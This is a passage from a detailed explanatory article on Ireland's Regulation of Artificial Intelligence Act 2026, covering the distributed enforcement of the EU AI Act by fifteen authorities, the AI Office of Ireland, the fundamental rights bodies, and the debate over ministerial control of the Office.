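# Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 and its distributed enforcement of the EU AI Act

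## What EU law required and how Ireland chose its model

The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (the Irish Act) is the law under which Ireland enforces the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It relies on about fifteen existing regulators, each supervising AI in its own field, and creates a new body, the AI Office of Ireland, to coordinate them. President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July 2026, as her office announced in *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the Irish Act into operation on 31 July, except for two paragraphs of a definition in section 78.

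The Irish Act adds no new rules about AI itself, so companies that make or use AI systems have the same duties concerning those systems in Ireland as elsewhere in the EU. The department that sponsored the Bill describes the Act in *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) as a technical measure that adds nothing to the obligations in EU law. That is largely accurate, but the Act does give companies new duties towards Irish officials, because it makes it an offence to obstruct an inspector or to ignore a prohibition notice without a reasonable excuse.

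### The rules that already applied

The EU AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds people and companies in every member state without needing a national law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Irish firms therefore had to obey its first provisions, the bans that applied from February 2025, before the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament) had passed any law on the subject. The department's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) explains that the regulation binds directly, but a state needs its own law to supervise and enforce it. The Houses of the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says, somewhat loosely, that the Bill would give the regulation "domestic legal effect", which its duties already had.

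Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses such a system in the course of its work. If a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Public and private bodies can be either. The rules also apply to a firm outside the EU if it sells its system in the EU or if someone uses the system's output there. The law does not cover AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, or AI that exists solely for scientific research.

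The EU AI Act sets the duties of providers and deployers according to risk. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing that the parliament's library prepared for its members, describes the levels of risk. The EU bans some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A provider may sell a high-risk system only if it assesses the risks, controls the quality of its data, documents how the system works and makes sure that a human can oversee it. A system can count as high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include hiring, education, border control and critical infrastructure, and Annex I lists the safety laws. Some other systems carry only a duty of openness, such as telling people that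 they are talking to a chatbot. The law imposes few or no duties for the great majority of systems, including spam filters.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind well-known chatbots, fall outside these risk tiers. They can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Their providers have separate duties on transparency, copyright and cybersecurity, with more for models capable or widespread enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

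### What falls to Brussels and what to Dublin

The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its European AI Office, which is separate from the AI Office of Ireland. Member states enforce almost all the other rules, including the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency requirements.

The EU AI Act required each member state to designate authorities and lay down penalties by 2 August 2025. Each state needed at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market or in use and acts against breaches, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems. It also had to name a single point of contact for the Commission, other states and the public. Ireland narrowly met the deadline for designating authorities with the Designation Regulations, a legal order that named its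 first set of authorities and appeared in the official gazette on 29 July 2025. It did not have penalties in place until the Irish Act came into operation, almost exactly a year after the deadline.

By then the EU had changed the timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lynch and Davis trace it to the 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, which blamed part of Europe's weak competitiveness on administrative burdens and inconsistent regulation. Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. The text that Parliament approved on 16 June largely kept to that agreement, according to Hayes Solicitors' *The European Parliament and Council Reach Agreement on the AI Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days after the President signed the Irish Act.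 Under the Omnibus, the main dates are as follows.

| Rules | Apply from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | National authorities |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | European Commission |
| Duties of openness | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking AI-generated content, if the system was on the market before August) | National authorities |
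| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | National authorities |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | National authorities |

The Irish regulators received their powers sixteen months before the first of the high-risk rules take effect. Enforcing those rules will be the largest part of their work. Besides postponing the high-risk rules, the Omnibus banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it removed AI-enabled machinery from the direct scope of those rules. In *EU AI Act implementation*, written for the research project ALFIE, public policy professor Philip Haynes also lists lighter obligations for smaller organisations among the changes.

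The amendments may also have moved some work from Dublin to Brussels. The Chartered Governance Institute (2026), a professional body for company secretaries, says they centralise enforcement for general-purpose AI in the European AI Office. The Commission already supervised the models themselves, so this would matter mainly if it also covers systems built on them, such as a chatbot whose maker also trained the underlying model. Most member states would then lose little work, but Irish regulators would lose some of the most prominent cases they might otherwise have had, because so many of the firms concerned have a base in Ireland. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state responsible for AI, called the country home to many of the world's leading providers of general-purpose models when she welcomed the Irish Act.

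The presence of those firms also affects how outsiders see Irish enforcement. In November 2026, music industry witnesses told an Oireachtas committee that people abroad regard Ireland as a light-touch regulator of AI because it depends on the technology sector (The Irish Times, *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation*, 2026). James Geoghegan, a member of the Dáil (the lower house) for the governing party Fine Gael, thought the remarks "fairly charged". The witnesses have an interest in the matter, and while their remarks are evidence of Ireland's reputation, they are little evidence of how the new system works after four months. In any case, the Commission, not Ireland, enforces the copyright duties that the EU AI Act places on model providers, which are probably the duties musicians care about most.

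### One regulator or many

EU law let each member state decide how many authorities to have. Ireland's government began with a public consultation on how to implement the EU AI Act, which the enterprise department opened on 21 May 2024, about seven weeks before the Act appeared in the EU's official journal. The consultation mainly concerned what the department called the configuration of the national competent authorities, meaning how many there should be and which bodies should take on the role. The department later published the submissions and a summary.

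On 4 March 2025 the government approved a recommendation from Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, for a "distributed model" in which existing regulators would each enforce the EU AI Act in their own sector. The announcement the next day named eight of them and left the rest, along with the choice of a lead body, to a later decision. On 22 July 2025 the government added five more market surveillance authorities. The General Scheme cites both decisions as the basis for the arrangement, including a central authority to coordinate the others and carry out some functions for all of them. The department published the full list of fifteen on 16 September 2025.

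The department says it chose this model to use the experience of regulators that have supervised banks or medical devices for years and know the firms, the products and how they go wrong. This is a good reason, because someone judging whether an AI tool for reading scans is safe needs to understand scans, and a new AI agency would have had to hire such people away from the bodies that already employ them.

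Spain, by contrast, was the first member state to set up a dedicated agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, which is both a market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. The contrast with a distributed model is limited, though, because the EU AI Act makes it hard for any country to have only one AI regulator. Under Article 74, the existing financial supervisor would normally oversee high-risk AI in financial institutions, while data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same conditions, would oversee AI in policing and border control.

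An obvious worry about Ireland's choice is that it spreads expertise too thinly. Article 70 requires every competent authority to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. Fifteen Irish bodies must meet this requirement, where one might have been enough, and they all recruit from the same small pool. An editorial in The Irish Times in August 2026 described the country as "spreading the burden widely", which can be read as praise or as a warning. The official remedy is the AI Office of Ireland, whose tasks include giving the other authorities access to technical and legal experts. Lynch and Davis think this task may be the government's way of satisfying Article 70. They also point out that EU law did not specifically require the office, which follows from Ireland's decision to distribute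 the work.

### From General Scheme to Act

Before an Irish government publishes a Bill, it usually publishes a General Scheme outlining what the Bill will contain, and a parliamentary committee examines it in a process called pre-legislative scrutiny. Burke sent the scheme for the AI Bill to the Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment on 28 January 2026. The department published it on 4 February, and the committee held its first hearing the same day. It held further hearings on 15 April, 6 May and 13 May. The committee also invited the public to comment on how Ireland should regulate AI, what the AI Office should do, and how the law would affect businesses, workers, consumers and public services.

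At the hearings the committee also had the outline of a Data Bill before it, because Burke meant to merge it with the AI Bill. William Fry's *Government Legislation Programme* (2025) lists a "Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Non-Personal Data Bill" among the government's priorities for autumn 2025, and *Priority Tech legislation for Irish Government* (2026), by the law firm Matheson, shows the combined Bill still in the summer 2026 programme. Yet the Bill published in June dealt only with AI. This may be simply because a shorter Bill was easier to pass before August.

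The government approved publication of the Bill on 17 June, and the text appeared on 19 June as Bill No. 69 of 2026, with 139 sections and four schedules. The Dáil began and completed its second stage, the debate on a Bill's general principles, on 24 June, and finished all remaining stages on 30 June. The Seanad (the upper house) completed its own second stage on 1 July. The Bill became law three weeks later, and Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) called it "somewhat unusual" that neither house had amended it.

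The Bill went from publication to signature in 32 days, which is short for a law of this size, and the pace limited the work of the parliament's own researchers. Lynch and Davis had planned to compare the Irish model with those of other member states but ran out of time to do so in the detail they wanted, and they warned members that they had not analysed every provision. They could find no public Regulatory Impact Analysis, the study of costs and effects that often accompanies a Bill. The closest document was a short test of how the EU AI Act would affect small firms, which the department had published in February 2025. On 23 June, the day before the Dáil debate, the committee had still not published the results of its consultation or its report on the General Scheme, so members began debating the Bill without the report that pre-legislative scrutiny is meant to produce.

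Ministers presented the Bill as implementing EU law. Smyth told the Dáil that it "neither adds to nor alters" what the EU AI Act requires of companies, according to the Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026). No Irish amendment could have changed those requirements, but the Bill also contained many choices that EU law had left open. Ireland did not have to create an AI office or let a minister direct parts of its work. It could have given the power to fine to someone other than an independent adjudicator, and it had some freedom over which kinds of obstruction to treat as crimes (the most serious now carry up to five years in prison). These choices make the Bill's quick passage harder to defend, and a committee report on them would have been useful.

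A stronger defence is that waiting until the autumn would have been risky. The Omnibus was not yet in force when the Dáil took up the Bill. If it had failed at the last step, the rules on high-risk uses would have begun to apply on their original date, 2 August 2026, without Irish penalties to enforce them. But the government was partly responsible for the shortage of time, because it published the General Scheme six months after the EU's deadline for penalties.

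Because of this haste, the Irish Act took its final shape while the EU was still changing the law it was supposed to enforce. ByrneWallace Shields' *Publication of the General Scheme on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) had pointed to this uncertainty, quoting an annex in which the department promised that the Omnibus would "continue to inform" its plans. When the department announced the opening of the AI Office, it said it would bring forward further legislation in autumn 2026 to deal with the Omnibus and with other requirements that it attributed to the complexity of the EU AI Act. Matheson, too, expected a second Act of parliament rather than a ministerial order. The announcement gave no further detail. The second Bill will probably concern the authorities' powers and whatever share of their work now belongs to the European AI Office, because the Omnibus's changes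 for companies, like the original duties, need no Irish law.

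## Which authority supervises what

In September 2025, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) published a list of fifteen authorities and welcomed them all as "newly designated", but Irish law covered only ten of them. The *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (the Designation Regulations) named two ministers and eight regulators. An amending order added the other five. It took effect on 31 July 2026, the same day as the Irish Act, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

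In its one-line summary of the amending order, the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, the department says only that the order adds "further bodies". These almost certainly include the five bodies that the government chose in July 2025. The General Scheme included plans for an amendment to cover them, and one of the five, the Workplace Relations Commission, cites the amended order as the source of its role.

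The delay mattered most for the bans. Emotion recognition in workplaces has been illegal since February 2025, but the Workplace Relations Commission, which now enforces that ban, had no legal role in it for almost eighteen months. Kris Shrishak (2025), a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, had warned of such gaps in July 2025, noting that the government's first list of regulators did not show who would enforce the rules on the high-risk uses in Annex III.

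It is less clear whether the amendment also made the AI Office of Ireland a market surveillance authority. Article 70(2) of the EU AI Act requires a state's single point of contact to be one. The General Scheme would have made the Office a market surveillance authority as a technical step, without giving it a sector to supervise, but the Bill made it only the single point of contact. William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role*, written before the amendment, concluded that Ireland would breach Article 70(2) unless the Office was designated some other way.

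The amending order was the obvious place to fix this, but there is no good evidence that it did. The Workplace Relations Commission still counts fifteen competent authorities, as The Irish Times did in August, and adding the Office would make sixteen. This is only weak evidence that the order did not designate the Office, because both may be repeating the government's figure from 2025. If the Office lacks the designation, the breach is mostly formal, since the Office does the work of a contact point either way.

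### The fifteen authorities

Article 74(3) almost entirely determined who supervises AI in products. It gives the task to the authority already responsible for the product's safety unless the state opts out, and Ireland did not, according to the department's General Scheme. Ireland has no central body for product safety, so the products in Annex I were divided among six regulators. The roles of the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission also largely followed from Article 74. The government had more discretion over the other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and energy supply, and the five later authorities mainly cover these uses.

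Mondaq's *Ireland publishes blueprint for national AI enforcement* lists the remits that the General Scheme proposed for four of the five authorities. The fifth, the National Transport Authority, probably supervises road traffic systems, which Annex III counts as critical infrastructure.

| Authority | Usual work | AI systems it supervises | Products whose certifiers it approves |
|---|---|---|---|
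| Central Bank of Ireland | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | High-risk AI in financial services (Article 74(6)) | None |
| Data Protection Commission | Data protection law | High-risk AI, including biometrics, in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes (Article 74(8)) | None |
| Health and Safety Authority | Safety at work | Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, non-domestic protective equipment and gas appliances; originally also machinery | None |
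| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Competition and consumer law | Toys, domestic protective equipment and gas appliances | None |
| Marine Survey Office | Safety of ships and boats | Recreational boats and personal watercraft | None |
| Commission for Communications Regulation | Telecoms and post | Radio equipment | Radio equipment |
| Commission for Railway Regulation | Railway safety | Cableways | None |
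| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medicines and medical devices | Medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices | The same devices |
| Workplace Relations Commission | Employment rights | Hiring and management of workers; emotion recognition at work | None |
| Coimisiún na Meán | Broadcasting and online safety | Audiovisual media services | None |
| Commission for Regulation of Utilities | Energy and water | Energy | None |
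| Health Service Executive | Runs public health services | Some high-risk uses in essential public services | None |
| National Transport Authority | Public transport | Probably road traffic systems | None |
| Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Enterprise policy | None of its own | Machinery, toys, lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, protective equipment, gas appliances |
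| Minister for Transport | Transport policy | None | Recreational boats, cableways |

The last column lists the four notifying authorities, which oversee certifiers and do not inspect AI systems themselves. Two of the four, the health products and communications regulators, are also market surveillance authorities, so they appear in both columns.

Some sources count only the thirteen regulators that supervise AI systems, while others include the two ministers and count fifteen competent authorities. Lynch and Davis list the enterprise minister among the market surveillance authorities. The 2025 order names him as a competent authority alongside them but assigns him no products to supervise.

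Under the order, the transport minister, not the railway regulator, has the notifying role for the product law on cable cars and similar installations. Some published descriptions of the order get this slightly wrong. Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update* calls the regulator a notifying authority for railway products, but the law concerned doesn't cover trains.

The Health and Safety Authority's remit has probably shrunk since 2025, because the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Commission must now adopt separate rules for machinery, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The authority will still supervise machinery under ordinary safety law, but its work under the EU AI Act now mainly covers lifts, pressure equipment and the other products on its list.

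Under section 48 of the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, a company that wants to test a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it can apply for permission to the market surveillance authority for its field. The authority must refuse if the company does not meet the conditions in Article 60(4) of the EU AI Act. The company then has 14 working days to request a review by an independent person, who can only recommend that the authority reconsider. In exceptional circumstances, an authority may also let a company put a high-risk system into use without the normal assessment, but must then tell the AI Office.

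### Three systems and their supervisors

The Central Bank supervises banks' use of AI to score the creditworthiness of individuals applying for loans, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. A bank using such software therefore answers to a supervisor it already knows, which is a strength of the distributed model. However, Article 74(6) limits the Central Bank's role to AI directly connected with the financial services a firm provides. A tool that the same bank buys to rank job applicants falls outside that limit, and its natural supervisor is the Workplace Relations Commission.

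According to its *WRC Role under EU AI Act*, the Workplace Relations Commission supervises AI systems that screen applications, rank candidates, allocate tasks, monitor performance or support decisions on promotion and dismissal. The EU AI Act bans hiring tools from inferring applicants' emotions from video interviews, except in narrow cases, and the commission is responsible for enforcing that ban.

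The commission has a ban to enforce but, by its own account, cannot enforce it until additional legislation gives it powers of supervision and enforcement. The Irish Act already lets every designated market surveillance authority appoint inspectors, and the commission does not explain why it needs more powers. Part of the reason may be that the order that brought the Act into operation left out two paragraphs of the definition that determines which authorities can use the Act's fining procedure.

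A worker who believes an AI tool discriminated against them can bring an ordinary employment or equality claim to the same commission without waiting for the new legislation, and the commission can consider how the employer used AI. A complaint under the EU AI Act can prompt the authority to examine the system, but it does not resolve the worker's dispute or bring compensation.

If software that looks for tumours in scans is a medical device that needs outside certification, the Health Products Regulatory Authority supervises it under the EU AI Act. The authority also approves the organisations that certify such devices, and companies must report serious incidents involving the devices to it. The high-risk rules for these products apply only from August 2028, but the authority already supervises them under medical device law.

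Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency could fall to two authorities. Emergency triage is a high-risk use in Annex III and may come within the Health Service Executive's remit for essential public services, but the software may also be a medical device, which would bring in a second authority. The executive also runs many of the hospitals that would use such software, so it could end up supervising itself. Article 70 requires competent authorities to act independently and impartially, and the executive probably could not do so in its own hospitals without a strict internal separation.

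Other overlaps come from older product safety rules. The consumer regulator supervises gas appliances for the home, and the Health and Safety Authority supervises those for other premises. Both regulators could therefore supervise a manufacturer that sells the same AI-controlled heater to households and hotels. The Data Protection Commission can also investigate almost any tool that processes personal data, including the hiring tool, under data protection law, whether or not the commission has a role under the EU AI Act.

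Section 63 of the Irish Act lets a market surveillance authority avoid duplicate investigations by signing a co-operation agreement with another such authority, the AI Office, a fundamental rights body, the police or several other bodies. The agreement must allow each party to share information that another needs for its work, and to stand back from a matter if it is satisfied that another party is dealing with it. In the case of the heater, the consumer regulator could leave the investigation to the Health and Safety Authority and pass on what it knows. The parties must send each agreement to the ministers concerned within a month and then publish it.

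These agreements are voluntary, and section 63 does not settle who should act if two authorities both want a case or neither does. They also give companies little protection, because an authority that breaks an agreement by opening a second investigation can still validly use its powers. But publishing the agreements should show companies which authority is likely to take the lead.

### The fundamental rights bodies

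Nine public bodies have a separate role in protecting people from high-risk AI. Section 53 of the Irish Act lists them: the Electoral Commission (An Coimisiún Toghcháin), Coimisiún na Meán, the Data Protection Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, the Ombudsman, the Ombudsman for Children and the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces. The minister can add others. Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission are also market surveillance authorities.

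Article 77 lets the nine bodies obtain documents that companies must keep under the EU AI Act, if the bodies need those documents to do their existing jobs. For example, the Human Rights and Equality Commission could ask for the technical documentation of a hiring tool that it suspected of rejecting older applicants. It could not use Article 77 to fine the company or take the tool off the market. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment therefore overstated the bodies' powers when it said they would be able to "oversee" high-risk systems.

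If the documents do not show whether the system breaks fundamental rights law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. Under section 59, the body must give its grounds and use a form that the minister sets by regulation. The authority considers the request and tells the body what it proposes to do. It must organise the test and share the results only if it has itself proposed that testing is required.

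Section 59 seems to give the rights bodies less than EU law does. Under the original Article 77(3), once a body makes a reasoned request, the authority "shall organise the testing" with that body's close involvement. The authority arguably needs some discretion, because it must judge whether a request is properly reasoned and find the staff and equipment for the testing. But section 59 sets no grounds for refusal, so an authority short of money could turn down a well-founded request. The rights body could challenge the refusal in court, where the EU regulation would prevail over a conflicting Irish provision.

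The Digital Omnibus may have changed how rights bodies obtain documents. Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, they would ask the market surveillance authority, which would collect the documents from the company if necessary. Section 59 still follows the original procedure, in which a rights body requests documents itself and informs the authority. If the final Omnibus kept the Commission's change, Ireland will need to amend the section, perhaps in the second Bill the government has promised. The change could help small bodies that do not know which company holds a document, but it would make them more dependent on the authorities.

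Funding is a further weakness. Article 70 requires adequate money and expert staff only for competent authorities, and seven of the nine bodies are not competent authorities. The article therefore does not guarantee the Ombudsman for Children, one of the seven, even one person who can read an AI system's technical file. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives these bodies time to prepare, because companies do not have to start keeping most of the relevant documents until December 2027.

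### Expertise, money and the question of whom to approach

The government's main reason for the distributed model is sector knowledge, which helps little where Ireland has no sector regulator. Education is one of the high-risk areas in Annex III, yet none of the fifteen authorities focuses mainly on schools or universities. Whichever of them supervises software that marks exams will have to learn about education as well as AI. Chatbots raise a similar problem, because the transparency duty covers a clothes shop's chatbot as well as a bank's.

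*Who Oversees AI in the EU*, a study of member states' plans a week before the August 2025 deadline, found that most of the few draft frameworks then available split market surveillance among several bodies, as Ireland does. The drafts were more likely to centralise the notifying role. Ireland has four notifying authorities, so it is somewhat less centralised in this respect.

Cyprus chose a more centralised design. The Future of Life Institute's overview of national authorities lists the Cypriot Commissioner of Communications as market surveillance authority, notifying authority and single point of contact. This makes it easier for companies to find the right office, and a single regulator can build one team of AI specialists. But that team must also understand medicine, employment and transport, or borrow that knowledge from other bodies. The choice is less obvious for Ireland than for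 Cyprus, because Ireland's many technology companies might create enough work to justify a large specialist regulator.

Critics of the Irish system have a stronger argument about funding. Shrishak urged the government to provide the necessary resources by August 2025, citing Article 70. The General Scheme later proposed a levy to fund the competent authorities' work on AI, but the government left it out of the Bill. William Fry identified funding as one of the main open questions. The Irish Act provides for payments to the AI Office but has no equivalent funding scheme for the sector regulators.

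This will probably affect some authorities much more than others. The Central Bank and the communications regulator already charge the industries they supervise, while the Workplace Relations Commission depends on public money. The Commission also has one of the broadest remits, since employers in every sector hire people. Ireland could end up supervising credit scoring carefully and hiring very little. EU law requires Ireland to report to the European Commission every two years on the money and staff of its competent authorities, and to assess whether they are adequate. The next report is due by August 2027, four months before the rules on high-risk uses begin to apply. It should show whether the weaker authorities have caught up.

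The confusion over whom to approach is easier to fix, at least for the public. The Data Protection Commission's *How do I report an issue* directs people to the AI Office's contact form for questions and reports about AI regulation. The Workplace Relations Commission does the same and says people must use the form to contact it as a market surveillance authority, but it also gives its own email address for further queries. Section 61 of the Irish Act allows people to complain either to the AI Office or directly to an authority, so nobody should lose a complaint by starting with the Office.

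Companies gain less from a single form. A group that sells insurance, runs a recruitment website and makes medical software would answer to three regulators, each with its own staff, practices and priorities. The Central Bank and the consumer regulator also have their own fining procedures. Such a group would already deal with several regulators under other laws, so the EU AI Act adds to an existing burden. The greater risk is that two authorities interpret the same rule differently. For example, an employer and a bank could receive different advice about how much human oversight a high-risk system needs, although the EU AI Act sets the same requirement for both.

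## The AI Office of Ireland: its tasks and its independence

The AI Office of Ireland exists mainly to prevent this kind of conflicting advice. Its legal name is Oifig IS na hÉireann, where IS stands for *intleacht shaorga*, the Irish for artificial intelligence. Section 9 of the Irish Act gives the Office six tasks, three of which support the other authorities. The Office coordinates these authorities so that they apply the EU AI Act consistently, helps them share information and investigate jointly, and gives them access to technical, legal and regulatory experts. It also promotes AI innovation and literacy, informs the public about AI and the rights and duties in the EU AI Act, and advises the enterprise minister on request. The minister can add related functions by order, which either house of the Oireachtas can annul within 21 sitting days.

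### Coordination without command

None of these tasks lets the Office overrule a sectoral regulator or settle a dispute between two. If the Central Bank and the Workplace Relations Commission disagree about how much human oversight a high-risk system needs, the Office can bring them together, find an expert and suggest a common reading, but either regulator can keep its own view. Section 9(4) gives the Office all powers "necessary or expedient" for its functions, but it is hard to read that as a power to command regulators, because the function is only to "encourage" consistency. Jean Carberry, an official in the enterprise department, described the Office as a shared interpretive resource, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*. That seems about right. A lasting disagreement would have to wait for a court or European Commission guidance.

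There is good reason for this restraint, because EU law protects the independence of some of the regulators, including the Data Protection Commission and the Central Bank, and an Irish coordinating body could not simply give them orders. But consistency then depends on goodwill and the quality of the Office's advice. A regulator with its own AI specialists will have little reason to listen unless the Office's experts know something its own do not.

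Under section 60, a market surveillance authority must send the Office a copy of every serious incident report and of its annual report to the Commission. When a deployer notifies the authority of an assessment of how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, the authority must also send the Office the results. The Office may therefore be the first to notice when two regulators treat similar incidents differently.

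Section 45 requires the Office to set up a co-operation forum where the competent authorities can coordinate and exchange information. The section is one sentence long and does not specify how often the forum meets or how it reaches decisions. The authorities had already begun meeting without the forum when the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment invited all fifteen to a National AI Implementation Committee on 16 September 2025.

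The forum is for competent authorities, which leaves out seven of the nine fundamental rights bodies. In April 2026 one of the seven, the Ombudsman for Children's Office, proposed in its *OCO Submission Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the rights bodies be brought into the formal co-operation structures and that the AI Office be obliged to run a support programme for them. Sections 42 and 45 include neither measure. The rights bodies can still sign individual co-operation agreements under section 63, and the AI Office could presumably invite them to meetings, but they have no right to a seat.

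### Contact point, register and sandboxes

Section 42 makes the Office Ireland's single point of contact, a role that the enterprise minister had held since 2025. A foreign regulator with a question about an Irish company's system can write to the Office without first working out which of the fifteen authorities supervises it. Section 44 lets the Office sign co-operation agreements with similar bodies abroad, and publish them if all parties consent.

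Under section 43 the Office must also keep an AI register with four kinds of entry:

- every use of a banned AI practice in Ireland
- every serious incident that providers report involving a high-risk system in Ireland
- high-risk systems that act as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic, electricity or water supply
- any other AI incident or notification in Ireland that the EU AI Act requires someone to report.

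The infrastructure systems are included because EU law requires them to be registered nationally, while most other high-risk uses go into an EU database. The first category will be harder to fill because those responsible for an illegal practice are unlikely to report it, so the Office will depend on what the regulators discover. Section 43 does not specify whether a strong suspicion is enough for an entry or whether an adjudicator must first have found a breach.

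It is also unclear who will be able to read the register. The Office must keep it in a "secure and accessible format", but section 43 does not expressly require publication. Lynch and Davis note that the General Scheme described the register as a central store of compliance and enforcement data that would support transparency. A register open only to regulators would help them coordinate but would be of little use to anyone else.

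Even if public, the section 43 register would fall short of what the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) wanted. IHREC's *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026) called for a compulsory national register of the AI systems that public bodies use. Unless something goes wrong, the section 43 register will probably not show whether a welfare office uses AI to select claims for checking.

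The Office can also set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision before selling them. The original EU AI Act required every member state to have at least one operating by 2 August 2026, two days after the Office came into existence. The Irish Act provides only that the Office "may" establish one, and the minister may set the detailed rules by regulation after consulting other ministers. Under the General Scheme, the Office would have issued guidelines itself.

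The General Scheme would also have let the Office give small companies priority access to the sandbox. Lynch and Davis point out that the Bill omits this provision, although William Fry still lists it among the features of the Irish system. The omission probably matters little, because Article 62 of the EU AI Act requires priority for small companies anyway.

Section 47 allows developers in a sandbox to use personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if they meet the conditions in Article 59. The system they are developing must serve a substantial public interest in a field such as public health or transport safety. For example, a developer might train a disease-detection system on records that a hospital collected while treating patients. The Office must involve the Data Protection Commission in supervising any sandbox that uses personal data.

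### What the minister controls

Section 9(5) makes the Office independent in performing its functions, but the provision begins "Subject to this Act", and several other sections give the minister influence over the Office.

The mildest is section 9(2)(c), which requires the Office to have regard to the policies and objectives of the government and of individual ministers, meaning it must consider them but need not follow them. This applies to everything the Office does, including coordination. If the transport minister wanted self-driving vehicles on the roads quickly, the Office would have to consider that when helping regulators agree on how to supervise the vehicles.

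Section 11 lets the enterprise minister direct the Office in writing to comply with government policy on AI, and the Office must obey. The minister has to lay a copy of the direction before both houses of the Oireachtas, but they cannot annul it, although they can annul an order adding to the Office's functions. The minister's power to direct the Office does not cover adjudication and fines under Part 6 or three of the tasks in section 9.

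| Task of the Office | Can the minister direct it to follow government AI policy? |
|---|---|
| Coordinating the authorities (section 9(1)(a)) | No |
| Helping them share information and investigate jointly (9(1)(b)) | No |
| Giving them access to experts (9(1)(e)) | No |
| Promoting innovation and literacy (9(1)(c)) | Yes |
| Informing the public (9(1)(d)) | Yes |
| Advising the minister (9(1)(f)) | Yes |
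| Functions that the minister adds by order (9(1)(g)) | Yes |
| Single point of contact, AI register and sandboxes (42, 43 and 46) | Yes |

The co-operation forum is harder to classify, because it has its own section but does the work described in section 9(1)(a) and (b). Section 43 leaves open whether the register is published, so a government with a policy of keeping it closed could probably direct the Office to follow that policy.

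The minister's power over appointments may matter more than his power to issue directions, which are at least public. Under the text that the Oireachtas passed, the minister chooses the seven board members from candidates whom the Public Appointments Service, the state recruitment body, recommends after a selection process. However, he could name the first board directly, and he could also name the first chief executive. The board will recruit later chief executives under public service rules but needs his consent to appoint them.

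An office that had to open within days of the Act's signature could not wait for a board to form and recruit a chief executive, but the effects of this shortcut could last for years. Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland* (2026) gives the board members' terms as five years, but section 14 limits the chair and three of the first members to four years and the other three members to three years. The minister can then reappoint them without a selection process, for up to eight years in total. Someone could therefore serve on the board until 2034 without having competed for the place.

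The minister can remove a board member for misconduct, for incapacity, or if he is satisfied that removal is necessary for the board to oversee the Office effectively. He must give reasons, consider the board's views and allow the member 30 working days to respond. Parliament receives a statement of reasons if the board dismisses the chief executive, but section 19 does not provide for one when the minister removes a board member.

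The enterprise minister also funds the Office. Each year he "may advance" it whatever sum he determines with the consent of the public expenditure minister. There is no minimum and no levy on industry. Both ministers must also agree to the number of staff and their pay, although the Office can hire consultants without their approval. Yearly grants are an ordinary way to fund Irish public bodies, and parliament has to vote the money. This case is unusual because the enterprise minister, who sets the Office's budget, is also one of the competent authorities it has to coordinate.

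### The dispute over independence

Much of the criticism came before the Bill. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025) reports that Joe O'Brien, executive director of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence in October 2025 that the office should be an independent body with a dedicated budget and a commissioner. The office was then still part of the enterprise department. In its first interim report, in December, the committee also asked for the office to have independence, resources and technical experts. According to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*, the committee was concerned about conflicts of interest between the state's own use of AI and its support for AI regulators.

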